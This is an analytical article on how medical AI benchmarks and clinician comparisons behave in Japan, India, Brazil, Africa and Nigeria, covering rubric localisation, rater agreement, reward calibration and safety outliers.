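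About a third of the problems the reviewers flagged came from HealthBench itself. One rubric, for a breastfeeding woman taking the antidepressant sertraline, gave 7 points for suggesting that she split or skip doses when tired, but took away 10 for recommending such changes without telling her to consult her psychiatrist first. Another took away 8 points for telling a caller to follow the emergency dispatcher's instructions, which is good advice. A translation keeps these errors, so some of the difference between the translated and localised scores comes from repairing HealthBench rather than adapting it to Japan.

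Localised rubrics also go out of date. JHealthBench-L relies on Japan's 2025 guidelines for high blood pressure and its 2026 rules on catch-up HPV vaccination, and someone will have to revise the criteria when these change. The original work took about an hour of physicians' time per case.

### How rankings can hold while verdicts are wrong

The JHealthBench-L team tested 18 models in October and November 2026 with both the translated and the localised versions. The average score was only 0.027 higher on the localised version, and the order of the models was similar. The team measured the similarity with Kendall's tau, which compares the models two at a time:

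τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of model pairs in the same order on both versions, and D is the number whose order reversed. Eighteen models form 153 pairs, so a result of 0.817 means that 139 pairs kept their order and 14 reversed.

Some of the reversals could affect which model someone chooses. Weblab-MedLLM, an open model with extra training on Japanese medical material, scored higher than GPT-6.1-Sol on the translated version (0.517 to 0.497) but lower on the localised version (0.510 to 0.574).

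Agreement was worse for individual verdicts. In 44 cases the conversation was the same in both versions, so the team could grade identical answers with both rubrics. Verdicts flipped on 17.7% of the criteria whose text had changed. Some of these flips were noise, because the grader's verdicts also flipped on 7.3% of the criteria that were the same in both versions.

Subtracting 7.3 from 17.7 slightly underestimates the real changes, since noise can also hide one. If c is the share of verdicts that should change and n is the share that noise flips, then

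observed flips = c(1 − n) + (1 − c)n

With n = 7.3%, the observed flip rate of 17.7% gives a c of about 12%. For criteria adapted specifically to Japan, verdicts flipped 25.5% of the time, which gives a c of about 21%. These estimates assume that noise is equally common for changed and unchanged text. It may not be, because verdicts flipped on 10.7% of the criteria that GPT-5.5 had only retranslated in different words.

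Rankings can stay the same despite so many wrong verdicts because a bad criterion often lowers every model's score by the same amount. As with EpiQAL, a rank correlation can't detect this shared loss. In the chest-pain case, the translated rubric offered 9 points for giving a Brazilian emergency number. None of the 54 answers, three from each model, earned those points, but 48 did with the localised rubric.

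Other bad criteria take more points from better-informed models. Hisada and colleagues give the example of an Italian conversation about a cough syrup. They used the conversation to brief the physicians and left it out of the final test. If a translator replaced only the brand name with a Japanese one, the rubric would be wrong because the Japanese product has different ingredients. A model that knew those ingredients and stated them correctly would lose points, while a model that didn't mention them would not.

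The scores fit this pattern. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.078 higher on the localised version than on the translated one, while the small Qwen3-8B scored 0.021 lower. The gap between the best and worst of the 18 models widened from 0.276 to 0.342, so the strongest models had a larger lead than the translated version showed.

Errors in opposite directions also cancel out in an average. In the 44 cases with identical conversations, the average score rose by 0.018, which could be chance. A translated test may be good enough for a rough ranking of models, but it isn't reliable enough for a developer who needs to know whether a model gives the right emergency number. Even with localised criteria, graders can reach different verdicts. Two physicians who graded the same answers against the same Japanese criteria disagreed on about a quarter of them.

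### An Indian chatbot graded by HealthBench

*Beyond the Rubric* (Dey et al., 2025) used HealthBench to test Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot that answers questions about sexual and reproductive health for women in an underserved part of Mumbai. The chatbot answered 244 of 330 single-message HealthBench questions and declined the rest, mainly because they concerned places it had no information about or needed expert knowledge. Its answers consistently scored low, although local healthcare providers had rated several of them highly.

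| Question | Myna Bolo's answer | Criterion it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Can I breastfeed in public, and what are the laws? | No Indian law forbids it, and a shawl can give privacy | Mentions that the United States protects it |
| What does it cost to have a coil fitted? | Free in government hospitals; the device costs 150 to 300 rupees in a shop | Explains insurance cover and prices of up to $1,300 without it |
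| Which fish are safe in pregnancy? | Rohu, katla, pomfret, salmon, sardines and some hilsa | Lists seven high-mercury fish to avoid, such as shark and king mackerel |
| I gave birth two weeks ago, cry every day and want medicine, maybe herbal | Talking to family, turmeric milk, meditation, chamomile tea, and a doctor if the feelings don't go away | Names prescription medicines such as sertraline |
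| "heavy bleed 48 need red flags??" | Advice about bleeding for 48 hours | Advice for a woman aged 48 |

The criteria on breastfeeding law and the cost of a coil are unsuitable for a woman in Mumbai. But neither question names a country, so a general-purpose model would have to guess where she lives. Adding her location to the question and the rubric would make the test fairer to Myna Bolo and other models.

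The fish question is less clear-cut. Rohu and katla are sensible suggestions in India, but people there also eat shark and relatives of the king mackerel, so a warning about mercury would be useful in Mumbai too, even if the rubric's list came from an American market. The bleeding question is not about region, because "48" is just as ambiguous in the United States.

The depression case is the most worrying of the five. Dey and colleagues reasonably argue that a chatbot shouldn't suggest prescription drugs without a consultation. But a woman who has cried every day since giving birth needs someone to assess her soon and ask whether she has thought of harming herself. Myna Bolo's answer was that her feelings were normal and that she should see a doctor if they didn't go away. Warm milk and meditation are not adequate treatment, even if they are familiar and acceptable to her. A good local rubric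 would not require drug names, but it would still mark this answer down.

These examples show that HealthBench can penalise good local advice, but not how often it does. Dey and colleagues selected seven cases for discussion and don't report how many of the low scores had a regional cause. Some of the researchers work for the foundation that built Myna Bolo, so independent Indian clinicians would have been better placed to judge the answers. The researchers still consider HealthBench a useful base and suggest adding dated, region-specific checks.

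### Do models know national guidelines?

Researchers can write new questions from a country's own guidelines instead of adapting foreign ones. Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026) did this in *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* with 178 official Brazilian guidelines, which managers in the public health system must follow. Their test, HealthBench-BR, consists of 1,780 true-or-false statements and, despite its name, contains no HealthBench conversations. GPT-5.2 wrote the statements in pairs, one matching the guideline and the other with a changed detail, such as the dose or the time between check-ups.

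The researchers used half of the guidelines for training and half for testing. On the test half, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 79.3%, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort 78.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 77.6%. Guessing alone would give 50%, so these scores look better than they are. If a model answers a share k of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/2. A score of 79.3% therefore corresponds to answering about 59% of the questions correctly without guessing.

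Access to the guidelines made a large difference. Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller and older model, scored 59.4% on its own and 90.0% when software retrieved relevant passages for it. It scored 83.9% without retrieval after further training on rewritten versions of the guidelines and then on true-or-false questions. The questions came only from the training half, but the rewritten guidelines covered both halves, so the model had been trained on the material in the test. The results suggest that models mostly lack the information rather than the ability to use it. A health ministry could supply that information by publishing its guidelines in a form that software can search.

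HealthBench-BR doesn't show what models rely on when they haven't learned the Brazilian rule. A changed dose may be wrong in every country, so a model that accepts it isn't necessarily following an American guideline. Martony Demes da Silva's *Avaliação de Modelos de Linguagem para o Suporte à Decisão Médica* reports more direct evidence from cases in Brazilian medical residency exams. In preliminary results, GPT-4 and Llama 3 reasoned well but often favored international guidelines over Brazil's national standards.

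CPGBench covers more countries. For *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines. For each recommendation, the model DeepSeek-R1 wrote a conversation in which a clinician applies it. In one test, the researchers showed a model the whole conversation and asked it to identify the recommendation and name the guideline. In the other, they cut the conversation off just before the clinician applied the recommendation and checked whether the model's reply included it.

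| Model | Identified the recommendation | Named the guideline | Included the recommendation in its reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

Tan and colleagues describe the difference between the first and last columns as a gap between knowing guidelines and applying them. But the recommendation was already in the conversation when the models were asked to identify it, so success may only reflect reading comprehension. Naming the guideline is a better test of prior knowledge, and every model named it correctly for fewer than a third of the recommendations.

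The last column probably makes the models look worse than they are. A reply can be good without including the one recommendation the conversation was built around, for example if it asks a sensible question first. Clinicians also reviewed a sample of the conversations and found some clinically unreasonable content, such as an inadequate explanation of a treatment's risks, in more than half of them.

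Most models were best at naming guidelines from the United Kingdom, the United States and the World Health Organization. GPT-5 led in most regions, but Chinese models such as DeepSeek-R1 did better on guidelines from mainland China. A model's knowledge of guidelines therefore seems to depend partly on where its developer is based.

CPGBench can't show how large this effect is in most LMICs. 88% of its recommendations come from Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany, the United States and Australia. It includes no national guidelines from Africa, South Asia or Latin America, although the World Health Organization's guidelines may apply there.

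Knowing which recommendations conflict would also help. If Canada and Germany recommend the same vaccine, a correct answer doesn't show that the model knows either country's guideline. Researchers could describe the same patient in two countries whose guidelines conflict and check whether the model's advice changes to match.

### Local remedies and evidence that they work

Local practice is a poor basis for a reference answer when nobody knows whether the practice works. *Africa Health Check* (Nimo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more than 100 herbal remedies from ten African countries. It included a remedy only if published research reported results and safety comparable to those of a standard drug. One of the remedies is bitter leaf, which people in Uganda use for fever and malaria.

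Each multiple-choice question offered two herbal remedies and two Western treatments, and the reference answer was always one of the herbal remedies. One version of the questions gave only the answer options, and the other also described the patient and asked which herbal plant would be most appropriate. Adding the description raised the accuracy of BioMistral-7B, a small medical model, from 26.4% to 49.5%.

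This result mostly reflects the model no longer choosing Western treatments, which the question ruled out, rather than good use of local context. It picked the right plant 49.5% of the time and the wrong plant 48.7% of the time, about what random guessing between the two would produce. UltraMedicalLLM-70B did somewhat better, picking the right plant in 58% of the cases in which it chose a plant.

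In a second test, Nimo and colleagues compared how likely a model was to complete a sentence with the herbal remedy or with the Western drug. Their Cultural Bias Score is the share of prompts for which the Western drug was at least as likely. Without examples in the prompt, three small medical models scored between about 0.73 and 0.80. The researchers interpret this as a built-in bias toward Western medicine. Part of it could come from word frequency, since models usually assign a higher probability to a common drug name than to a rare botanical one.

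The bigger problem is that the score counts every preference for a Western drug as bias. That is fair only if the two treatments work equally well, which the researchers acknowledge may not always be true. They also say their scores don't measure whether an answer is correct or could harm a patient. Untreated malaria can kill a child within days, and a model that recommends a proven antimalarial drug over bitter leaf gives better advice, even in a village where everyone uses the leaf.

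A model should still know about bitter leaf. A patient may already be taking it, and a health worker may need to know whether it interacts with other medicines or has delayed the patient's visit to the clinic. A rubric could give points for recognising the remedy and asking about it, and take points away for recommending it in place of effective treatment.

### Should the answer depend on the language?

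Besides surveying professionals about whether medical answers should stay the same in every language, Bui and colleagues reviewed the published arguments and found that the two sides rarely respond to each other. The case for consistency runs roughly as follows:

1. Diseases and drugs affect the body in the same way whatever language the patient speaks.
2. Doctors everywhere can draw on the same international evidence.
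3. The correct answer to a medical question follows from that evidence.
4. Two people who ask the same question in different languages should therefore get the same answer, and if they don't, at least one of them has been badly served.

People who build tests by translation usually rely on this argument without stating it. For example, two of the tests in the review use questions translated from a Spanish medical examination into other languages, with the Spanish physicians' answers unchanged. Some evidence also supports the concern about harm. In one study that Bui and colleagues cite, GPT-4o and Qwen3 rated depression as less severe in Chinese than in English, a difference that would be hard to defend as respect for Chinese culture.

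The case for adapting answers starts from what patients can do with them:

1. Good advice depends on the available care, the local guidelines, the law, the cost and what the patient will accept.
2. These differ between countries and communities.
3. The language of a question is a clue to the asker's country and culture.
4. The correct answer may therefore differ between languages.

The third premise is the weakest part of the argument for consistency. Evidence alone doesn't produce a guideline, because somebody also has to decide how much a benefit is worth and who should pay for it. Bui and colleagues give the example of osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Specialists in the United States and in German-speaking countries read the same research, but American guidelines estimate fracture risk from bone density and a tool with about ten variables, while those in German-speaking countries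 use about 50 variables in addition to bone density, sex and age.

The third premise of the argument for adaptation is also weak, because language is a poor guide to where someone lives. If the model has the patient's location, most of the disagreement disappears.

It also helps to separate the parts of an answer that can vary from the parts that can't.

| Question | Same everywhere | Can differ by country |
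|---|---|---|
| How does heparin prevent blood clots? | The mechanism | Nothing |
| Which heparin should a patient have while off warfarin? | The need to prevent clots | The drug: JHealthBench-L replaced enoxaparin with unfractionated heparin |
| How should I be screened for bowel cancer? | How well each test detects cancer | The starting age, the test and how often to repeat it |
| Does bitter leaf cure malaria? | Whether it works | How many patients use it and what else they can get |

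A test could label each criterion in this way, then require the same verdict in every country for the mechanism and use a separate reference answer for each country's screening schedule. Models seem to need testing on such schedules, since Bui and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT did not reliably match its bowel cancer screening advice to the patient's country.

Some disagreements would remain even if we knew every patient's location. Myna Bolo told a woman with a late period to consider a pregnancy test "if there's a chance", and it lost points for not explicitly recommending a test if she was sexually active. Dey and colleagues defend the wording because of Indian taboos about sex before marriage. Others might worry that a young woman would miss the hint. Evidence about how women understand the two wordings could help, but it wouldn't settle how much weight to give privacy.

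Bui and colleagues' survey of 348 professionals found no consensus either. Anthropologists clearly favoured adaptation, but 53.7% of medical professionals and 61.2% of language-technology researchers chose consistency, averaged across the three countries. Of the six national groups in those two professions, only the German medical group differed significantly from an even split. The groups were small, though, so a moderate majority could easily go undetected. With 53 American medical professionals, for example, the margin of error is about 13 points either way.

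Asking language models to play the professionals is not a substitute for a larger survey. Bui and colleagues asked 11 open models the same question, telling them to answer as members of each profession. When answering as medical professionals, the models chose consistency 83.6% of the time, about 30 percentage points more often than real medical professionals did.

The survey covered only Germany, Spain and the United States. Bui and colleagues expect more support for adaptation in places where traditional medicine plays a larger role. Support could also be lower there, because a doctor in Lagos might object to a model that recommends cheaper treatment for Nigerians than for Germans. The researchers also found no study that tested whether patients do better with consistent or adapted answers.

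## Questions from local health workers, with local clinicians as the comparison

A test can have the right reference answers for a country and still contain questions that nobody there would ask. Exam writers prefer cases with one defensible answer, whereas a health worker asks about the patient she is with, the drugs she has in stock and the hospital she can refer to.

Health workers also write differently from examiners. In one Kenyan clinic, a patient's notes included "FGC", meaning "fair general condition", but GPT-4o read it as "female genital circumcision". Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues found the error when they reviewed the model's advice for *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026). An examiner would have spelled the phrase out, so an examination would not have revealed the problem.

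Several teams have collected questions from health workers and compared models' answers with those of local clinicians. These questions often have no single correct answer. The TRINDs study compared experts' answers with reference answers, but in these studies raters score every answer, and the models are compared with the clinicians' average score.

### Community health workers in Rwanda

In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) worked with 101 community health workers in four districts. These workers provide frontline care with only narrow training. After a day's training in December 2024, they spent three weeks recording questions in Kinyarwanda on their phones. They described a typical patient, the background, their own assessment and what they had done, then asked for advice. Nurses accepted 5,609 of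 the 7,143 recordings. Malaria came up in 1,133 of them, maternal and newborn health in 802, and gender-based violence in 72.

One health worker asked about a 52-year-old woman, weighing 38 kg, who had been speaking loudly during discussions to commemorate the 1994 genocide against the Tutsi. The health worker had taken her somewhere quiet and wanted to know what else to do. The clinician suggested post-traumatic stress disorder and said the woman needed a psychiatrist, in a reply of about 80 words that the paper presents as typical. Google's Gemini-2 wrote several hundred words on breathing exercises, questions to avoid, her low weight and places to refer her.

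The clinician's reply gives the health worker no steps to take that afternoon. Gemini's reply includes useful steps, but a health worker sitting beside a distressed woman would have to pick them out from advice on traditional healing and self-care.

The questions are probably more complete than those a real service would receive. Health workers were trained to include details such as the patient's age and the name of the disease, and nurses then rejected about a fifth of the recordings, some for giving too little information for a sound answer. A good adviser would respond to such questions by asking for the missing details, which the HealthBench experiment suggests models often fail to do.

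A follow-up study avoids this filter. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to record health workers' consultations with real patients in two other Rwandan districts. A model will read the transcripts and advise on diagnosis, treatment and referral, according to PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers*.

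### Scores, language and cost in Rwanda

In the original study, 14 general practitioners and six senior nurses wrote the human answers. Six other Rwandan doctors rated the answers to 524 randomly chosen questions on 11 measures, each scored from 1 to 5. The measures included agreement with medical consensus, omissions, possible harm and understanding of the local context. Two doctors rated each answer and discussed any scores that differed by more than one point. Rutunda and colleagues dropped 18 questions on which the raters could not resolve their disagreements.

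| Model | Mean score in English, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Gemini-2 Flash | 4.56 |
| GPT-4o | 4.53 |
| o3-mini | 4.49 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.16 |
| Meditron-70B | 3.99 |

Across both languages, Gemini-2 averaged 4.49 and GPT-4o 4.48. Gemini-2 scored an average of 0.83 points higher than the GPs, which puts the GPs at about 3.7. The clinicians did fairly well at avoiding irrelevant content (4.02 for GPs and 3.99 for nurses) but lost points for leaving out important information (3.38 and 3.28). Their weakest subject was family planning, where GPs averaged 3.42 and nurses 3.24.

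The raters judged 108 of the questions entirely in Kinyarwanda. Meditron's output in that language was unusable, and the other four models scored an average of 0.15 points lower than in English. That is a much smaller drop than HealMed found for open-ended answers in Swahili, perhaps because HealMed's average included weaker models and relied on a model grader. The Kinyarwanda questions also differed from the English ones, and the doctors may have been stricter or more lenient in Kinyarwanda, so the true drop could be somewhat larger or smaller.

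A model's answer cost an average of $0.0035 in English and $0.0044 in Kinyarwanda. Developers charge by the token, the unit of text that models process, and the same content takes more tokens in Kinyarwanda. GPs received $5.43 per answer and nurses $3.80, so a nurse's answer cost over 800 times as much as a model's in Kinyarwanda. Rutunda and colleagues think the clinicians' fees included a premium for consulting work. The models' figures also exclude phones, software and supervision.

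Checking the answers costs much more than generating them. The raters received $9.17 per assessment. Even at a tenth of that price, checking the answer to one question per working day from each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost over $13 million a year.

### Nurses' cases from Kenya

*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar study in Kenya. In workshops and later online, 145 nurses from three counties wrote 7,606 cases based on their work. Fifty-one doctors then answered them by hand, typically taking 10 to 15 minutes per case. More than half of the doctors had less than a year's experience, though early-career doctors often advise nurses in Kenya's public clinics.

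The researchers removed unsuitable cases and poor clinician answers, then sampled 507 cases from 12 areas, from newborn care to palliative care. Five models answered them in English in July and August 2025: GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma. Six family physicians with 10 to 16 years' experience rated the answers without being told who wrote them. When an answer's two raters differed by one point, the researchers used the lower score.

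| Measure (higher is better) | Doctors | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Follows medical guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Accurate, expert-level knowledge | 2.76 | 4.25–4.73 |
| Leaves out little critical information | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Any harm would be minor | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Harm is unlikely | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| Clear and professional | 3.95 | 4.65–4.80 |
| Contains little irrelevant material | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |
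| Avoids demographic bias | 4.86 | 4.91–4.94 |

OpenAI's o3 had the highest average on most measures. The doctors came closer on the use of local context, where they scored 4.33 and o3 scored 4.86.

Models with these averages can still make errors. On most measures, the researchers estimated that a model's answer had over a 90% chance of scoring at least 4, so up to one answer in ten could score 3 or less. The models' lowest averages were for omissions and irrelevant material. Mwaniki and colleagues did not measure hallucinations (invented facts), and the average harm score does not show whether the remaining errors were minor or potentially fatal.

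### Models trained for Nigerian mothers

Local training data can make a model better or worse. HelpMum, a Nigerian organisation, runs WhatsApp chatbots on pregnancy and vaccination. Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, by training it further on material from the chatbots and from health websites. This produced MamaBot-Llama for pregnancy and newborn care and Vax-Llama for vaccination.

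This study had no questions from health workers and no human answers for comparison. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100 questions on each subject. Two Nigerian physicians rated the answers from the original and fine-tuned models without knowing which was which.

| Result | Pregnancy: original / MamaBot-Llama | Vaccination: original / Vax-Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score out of 5 | 4.07 / 4.27 | 4.25 / 4.03 |
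| Medical errors flagged | 4 / 3 | 4 / 7 |
| Safety concerns flagged | 8 / 3 | 3 / 15 |
| Answers flagged as unsuited to the context | 2 / 1 | 6 / 16 |

Training Vax-Llama for Nigeria made its answers less suitable for use there. About two-thirds of the safety concerns about its answers involved the cold chain, which keeps vaccines refrigerated until use. One physician noted that the model underestimated the time limits on using a mixed vaccine during a power cut.

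Ajibade and colleagues suspect that the training data caused Vax-Llama's poor result. Clinicians contributed about 32% of the pregnancy data but none of the vaccination data, 89% of which GPT-4o had generated from web pages. That explanation is plausible, but the vaccination set was also only a quarter of the size and covered a different subject. The two physicians worked for HelpMum and were co-authors, which is normally a reason to distrust favourable ratings. This matters less for Vax-Llama, because HelpMum published a poor result for its own product.

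### Do models outperform clinicians?

In the Rwanda and Kenya studies, the models clearly received higher ratings than the clinicians. Whether they gave better advice depends on what the raters rewarded. The studies share several authors and nearly the same 11 measures, so a design flaw could affect both.

Answer length is the most obvious concern. The Kenyan doctors' answers had a median of 100 words, compared with 377 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1,015 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A longer answer has more room for alternative diagnoses and warnings, so it loses fewer points for omissions. However, o3 generally scored higher than Gemini, which wrote the longest answers.

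Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026, *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*) estimated that in Rwanda the odds of a higher rating rose by only 20% for each standard step in answer length. This suggests that length accounts for some of the models' lead but not most of it, though it's hard to be sure because nearly all the long answers came from models.

*Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the extra words may make answers more complete and empathetic. In March 2024, 36 doctors, nurses and community health workers in Lagos answered 15 questions that women had asked health coaches, first with their usual resources and then with ChatGPT-3.5. The answers written with ChatGPT averaged about 120 words, up from 75. Their median scores for completeness and empathy rose from 3 to 4, while the medians for accuracy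 and safety stayed at 4.

A more sensitive analysis found significant gains in accuracy and safety. But everyone first answered without ChatGPT, so some of the improvement could come from having already thought about the question.

The clinicians' task was also unusual. A doctor advising a nurse would normally talk to her, ask about anything unclear and leave out what she already knows. In the Kenyan study, the doctors had to write as if advising a nurse, and they could lose points for leaving out a step that every nurse knows. The prompt for the models instead told them to act as a professor of primary healthcare and use local guidelines. Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks were not equivalent.

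The volume of writing probably lowered the clinicians' scores too. The Kenyan doctors each wrote about 100 answers by hand, and the 20 Rwandan clinicians wrote 5,422 in total, about 270 each, for a fixed fee per answer. But the Kenyan researchers discarded 231 poor or incomplete answers from doctors before the comparison, which should have raised the doctors' scores.

Some of the ratings seem to reflect a general impression of the answer rather than a separate judgement on each measure. The Kenyan doctors scored only 2.99 for understanding and addressing the question, though they were reading cases written by Kenyan nurses in the language the doctors had trained in. Perhaps raters who found an answer lacking in detail marked it down on every measure that seemed related.

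The raters had no reference answers to check against, so their experience matters. Rutunda and colleagues describe the Rwandan raters as senior doctors, but Williams and colleagues report that they were GPs with three to five years' experience. The GPs they were rating had two to five years, so the raters may have missed mistakes they would have made themselves. Fluent writing can also hide mistakes, and may have done so in AfriMed-QA's blind ratings. But the Kenyan raters were much more experienced and still strongly preferred the models' answers.

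A bias towards machines is an unlikely explanation. Williams and colleagues estimated that the odds of a higher rating from the Rwandan raters were 2.65 times as great for human answers as for machine answers. The raw average ratings were higher for machine answers, so this estimate must depend on what the statistical model adjusted for.

### How much the raters agreed

Williams and colleagues measured agreement between the Rwandan raters with Cohen's kappa:

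κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The version they used weights each disagreement by the square of the difference in points, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. The average κ between raters was 0.32, which is low, particularly since the raters had already discussed their larger disagreements.

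Raters can agree on most answers and still have a low κ. Suppose two raters use only 4s and 5s, and each gives a 5 to 60% of the answers. By chance, they would differ on 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of them. If they actually differ on 33%, κ is 1 − 33/48, or 0.31, even though they give the same score two-thirds of the time and are never more than a point apart.

The Rwandan averages can therefore still be informative. Random disagreement is unlikely to produce a gap of 0.83 points over hundreds of answers, but it could easily produce the 0.03-point gap between Gemini-2 and GPT-4o in English. A single answer's score is much less reliable. In Kenya, κ for the models' answers ranged from −0.10 to 0.40 depending on the model and measure, so on some measures the raters agreed no better than chance about which answers were good. In Lagos, the raters agreed least about safety, where mistakes matter most.

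A fairer comparison would limit the models to about 100 words, give the doctors the same instructions and ask nurses what they would do after reading each answer. So far, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that models from 2024 and 2025 wrote fuller advice than mostly junior clinicians when each had one chance to reply. This is still useful because many health workers have nobody to ask, and the advice service that the Rwandan clinicians were imitating did not yet exist.

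### Dangerous answers behind a good average

A model can have a high average score and still give a few answers that would seriously harm patients. Suppose one model scores 4 on each of 100 questions, while another scores 5 on 95 of them and 1 on the other five, where its advice is dangerous. The second model has the higher average, 4.8 to 4.0, but a health ministry should probably choose the first.

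HelpMum's results show that an average safety score can change little even when safety gets worse. Vax-Llama averaged 3.98 for safety, compared with 4.29 for the original model, but the number of safety concerns rose from 3 to 15. The physicians' overall preference scores for the two models were almost identical.

Agweyu and colleagues found a similar contrast in real use. Physicians reviewed GPT-4o's advice in 1,469 consultations at 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024 and judged that 99% of it matched local guidelines, but they found potentially harmful recommendations in 7.8% of the consultations, including major safety concerns in 2.5%. In a later Kenyan trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, experts rated 3.1% of 1,000 model outputs as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 1.1% as unsafe and inappropriate.

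Clinicians make dangerous mistakes too. In the same 1,469 consultations, the reviewers had safety concerns about 37% of the clinicians' initial notes and rated the possible harm as severe or life-threatening in 9%. A model that is sometimes dangerous could still make care safer, as long as health workers follow its good advice and reject the bad.

Health workers with the least training may find it hardest to reject a model's bad advice. In Lagos, ChatGPT improved the community health workers' answers the most, but these workers were also less likely than doctors or nurses to report disagreeing with it. Even the Kenyan clinicians, who could examine the patient themselves, fully or partly adopted harmful advice in 67 of the 115 consultations where GPT-4o gave it.

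## Tests on the records of real patients

The doctors who rated answers in Rwanda and Kenya had no laboratory results to check those answers against. Patient records often include such results, so a researcher can show a model only what the clinic knew before the tests and compare the model's answer with what the patient turned out to have.

Records are also messier than cases written for a test. In one set of Nigerian records, 81% of patients had symptoms of fever but only 17.8% had a measured temperature of 38°C or higher. Someone writing a test case about a feverish patient will usually include a high temperature. A Vietnamese dataset includes a haemoglobin of 11 grams per litre, which is barely compatible with life and may come from a mix-up of units. Some measurements were never taken, and others are irrelevant to the illness. Records also contain whatever mix of diseases patients bring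 to the hospital, whereas every patient in TRINDs has a tropical or infectious disease.

### Viral or non-viral illness in Nigeria

*Pandemic-Potential Viruses are a Blind Spot for Frontier Open-Source LLMs* (Luebbert, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2025) uses records of 13,628 first encounters at four Nigerian hospitals. The records include vital signs, symptoms, other illnesses, housing, water supply and contact with animals. The task is to tell viral from non-viral illness before confirmatory results arrive. The answer affects who is isolated, who gets a scarce laboratory test and who gets antibiotics.

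The test uses only 1,829 of these patients:

- 481 viral cases had at least one confirmed viral infection other than HIV alone.
- 674 non-viral cases had at least five negative viral tests and no positive test.
- Another 674 non-viral cases were a random sample of malaria patients with no confirmed second infection.

Four open models (two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss, Llama 3.1 70B and a 70B version of DeepSeek-R1) did no better than random guessing when given only the patient's record. The researchers compared them with a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees, and XGBoost, a related method. The researchers also tested Google's small Gemma 4B before and after extra training. In the table, AUC is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen viral case above a randomly chosen non-viral one.

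| Method | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, trained on local records | 81% | 0.85 |
| Random forest, trained on local records | 79% | 0.84 |
| Always answering "non-viral" | 74% | 0.50 |
| Gemma 4B after training on local records | 68% | 0.66 |
| Clinicians' recorded guess | 54.8% | – |
| Gemma 4B before training | 26% | 0.42 |

The third row is not in the paper but follows from the case counts. Of the 1,829 cases, 1,348 are non-viral, and the researchers kept the same balance when they set aside a fifth of the cases for testing. Gemma's result before training fits this balance, since it labeled nearly every case viral and scored 26%, the share of viral cases.

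Judged by accuracy alone, the clinicians did worse than a rule that never detects a virus, and the random forest did only 5 points better. With about 366 test cases, its margin of error is about 4 points. But accuracy is a poor measure here because it depends on the mix of cases:

accuracy = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity

Here p is the share of viral cases, sensitivity is the share of viral cases a method detects, and specificity is the share of non-viral cases it rules out. Always answering "non-viral" gives a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%. This doesn't raise the AUC, so the random forest's AUC of 0.84 shows that it had learned something useful.

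After training, Gemma had a specificity of 72% and an accuracy of 68%. The paper's text doesn't give its sensitivity, but by the same formula it must have been about 57%. In this test, about 42% of the patients it flagged would have had a viral illness. The researchers chose the mix of cases, so it doesn't match the mix in the clinics. If only 5% of patients had a viral illness, about 10% of those flagged would have one.

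The random forest had a large advantage over the language models because it was trained on about 1,460 labelled patients from the same hospitals. Two further experiments gave the language models some of that information. In one, the prompt included the diagnoses (viral or not) of the 20 most similar patients in the training set. The larger gpt-oss model did about as well as averaging those 20 labels, and the other three models did worse. In the other experiment, the prompt included the random forest's prediction, but the models sometimes overrode it and were less accurate than the forest. These results are stronger evidence of a weakness than the first comparison, because the models had good local information and used it badly. They also rarely answered "unknown", although their instructions allowed it.

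Gemma's extra training had a flaw that is easy to see in the mathematics. Luebbert and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and learns from a score for each. If the model gave a probability p that the illness was viral, its score was

R = ½(tanh(m/2) + 1), where m = (2y − 1) log(p/(1 − p))

and y is 1 for a viral case and 0 for a non-viral one. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, this simplifies to p for a viral case and 1 − p for a non-viral one. Suppose that 60% of patients with certain findings have a virus. The average score for them is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.2p, which is highest when p is 1. The training therefore favours certainty even when the evidence is weak, and Gemma's answers did cluster near 5% and 95%. A score of 1 − (y − p)² would be highest, on average, at p = 0.6. A clinic with one isolation bed needs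 honest probabilities to decide which of two patients should have it.

The clinicians' 54.8% probably understates their ability. It comes from an optional field in which they could enter one suspected diagnosis at triage, before any further examination or tests.

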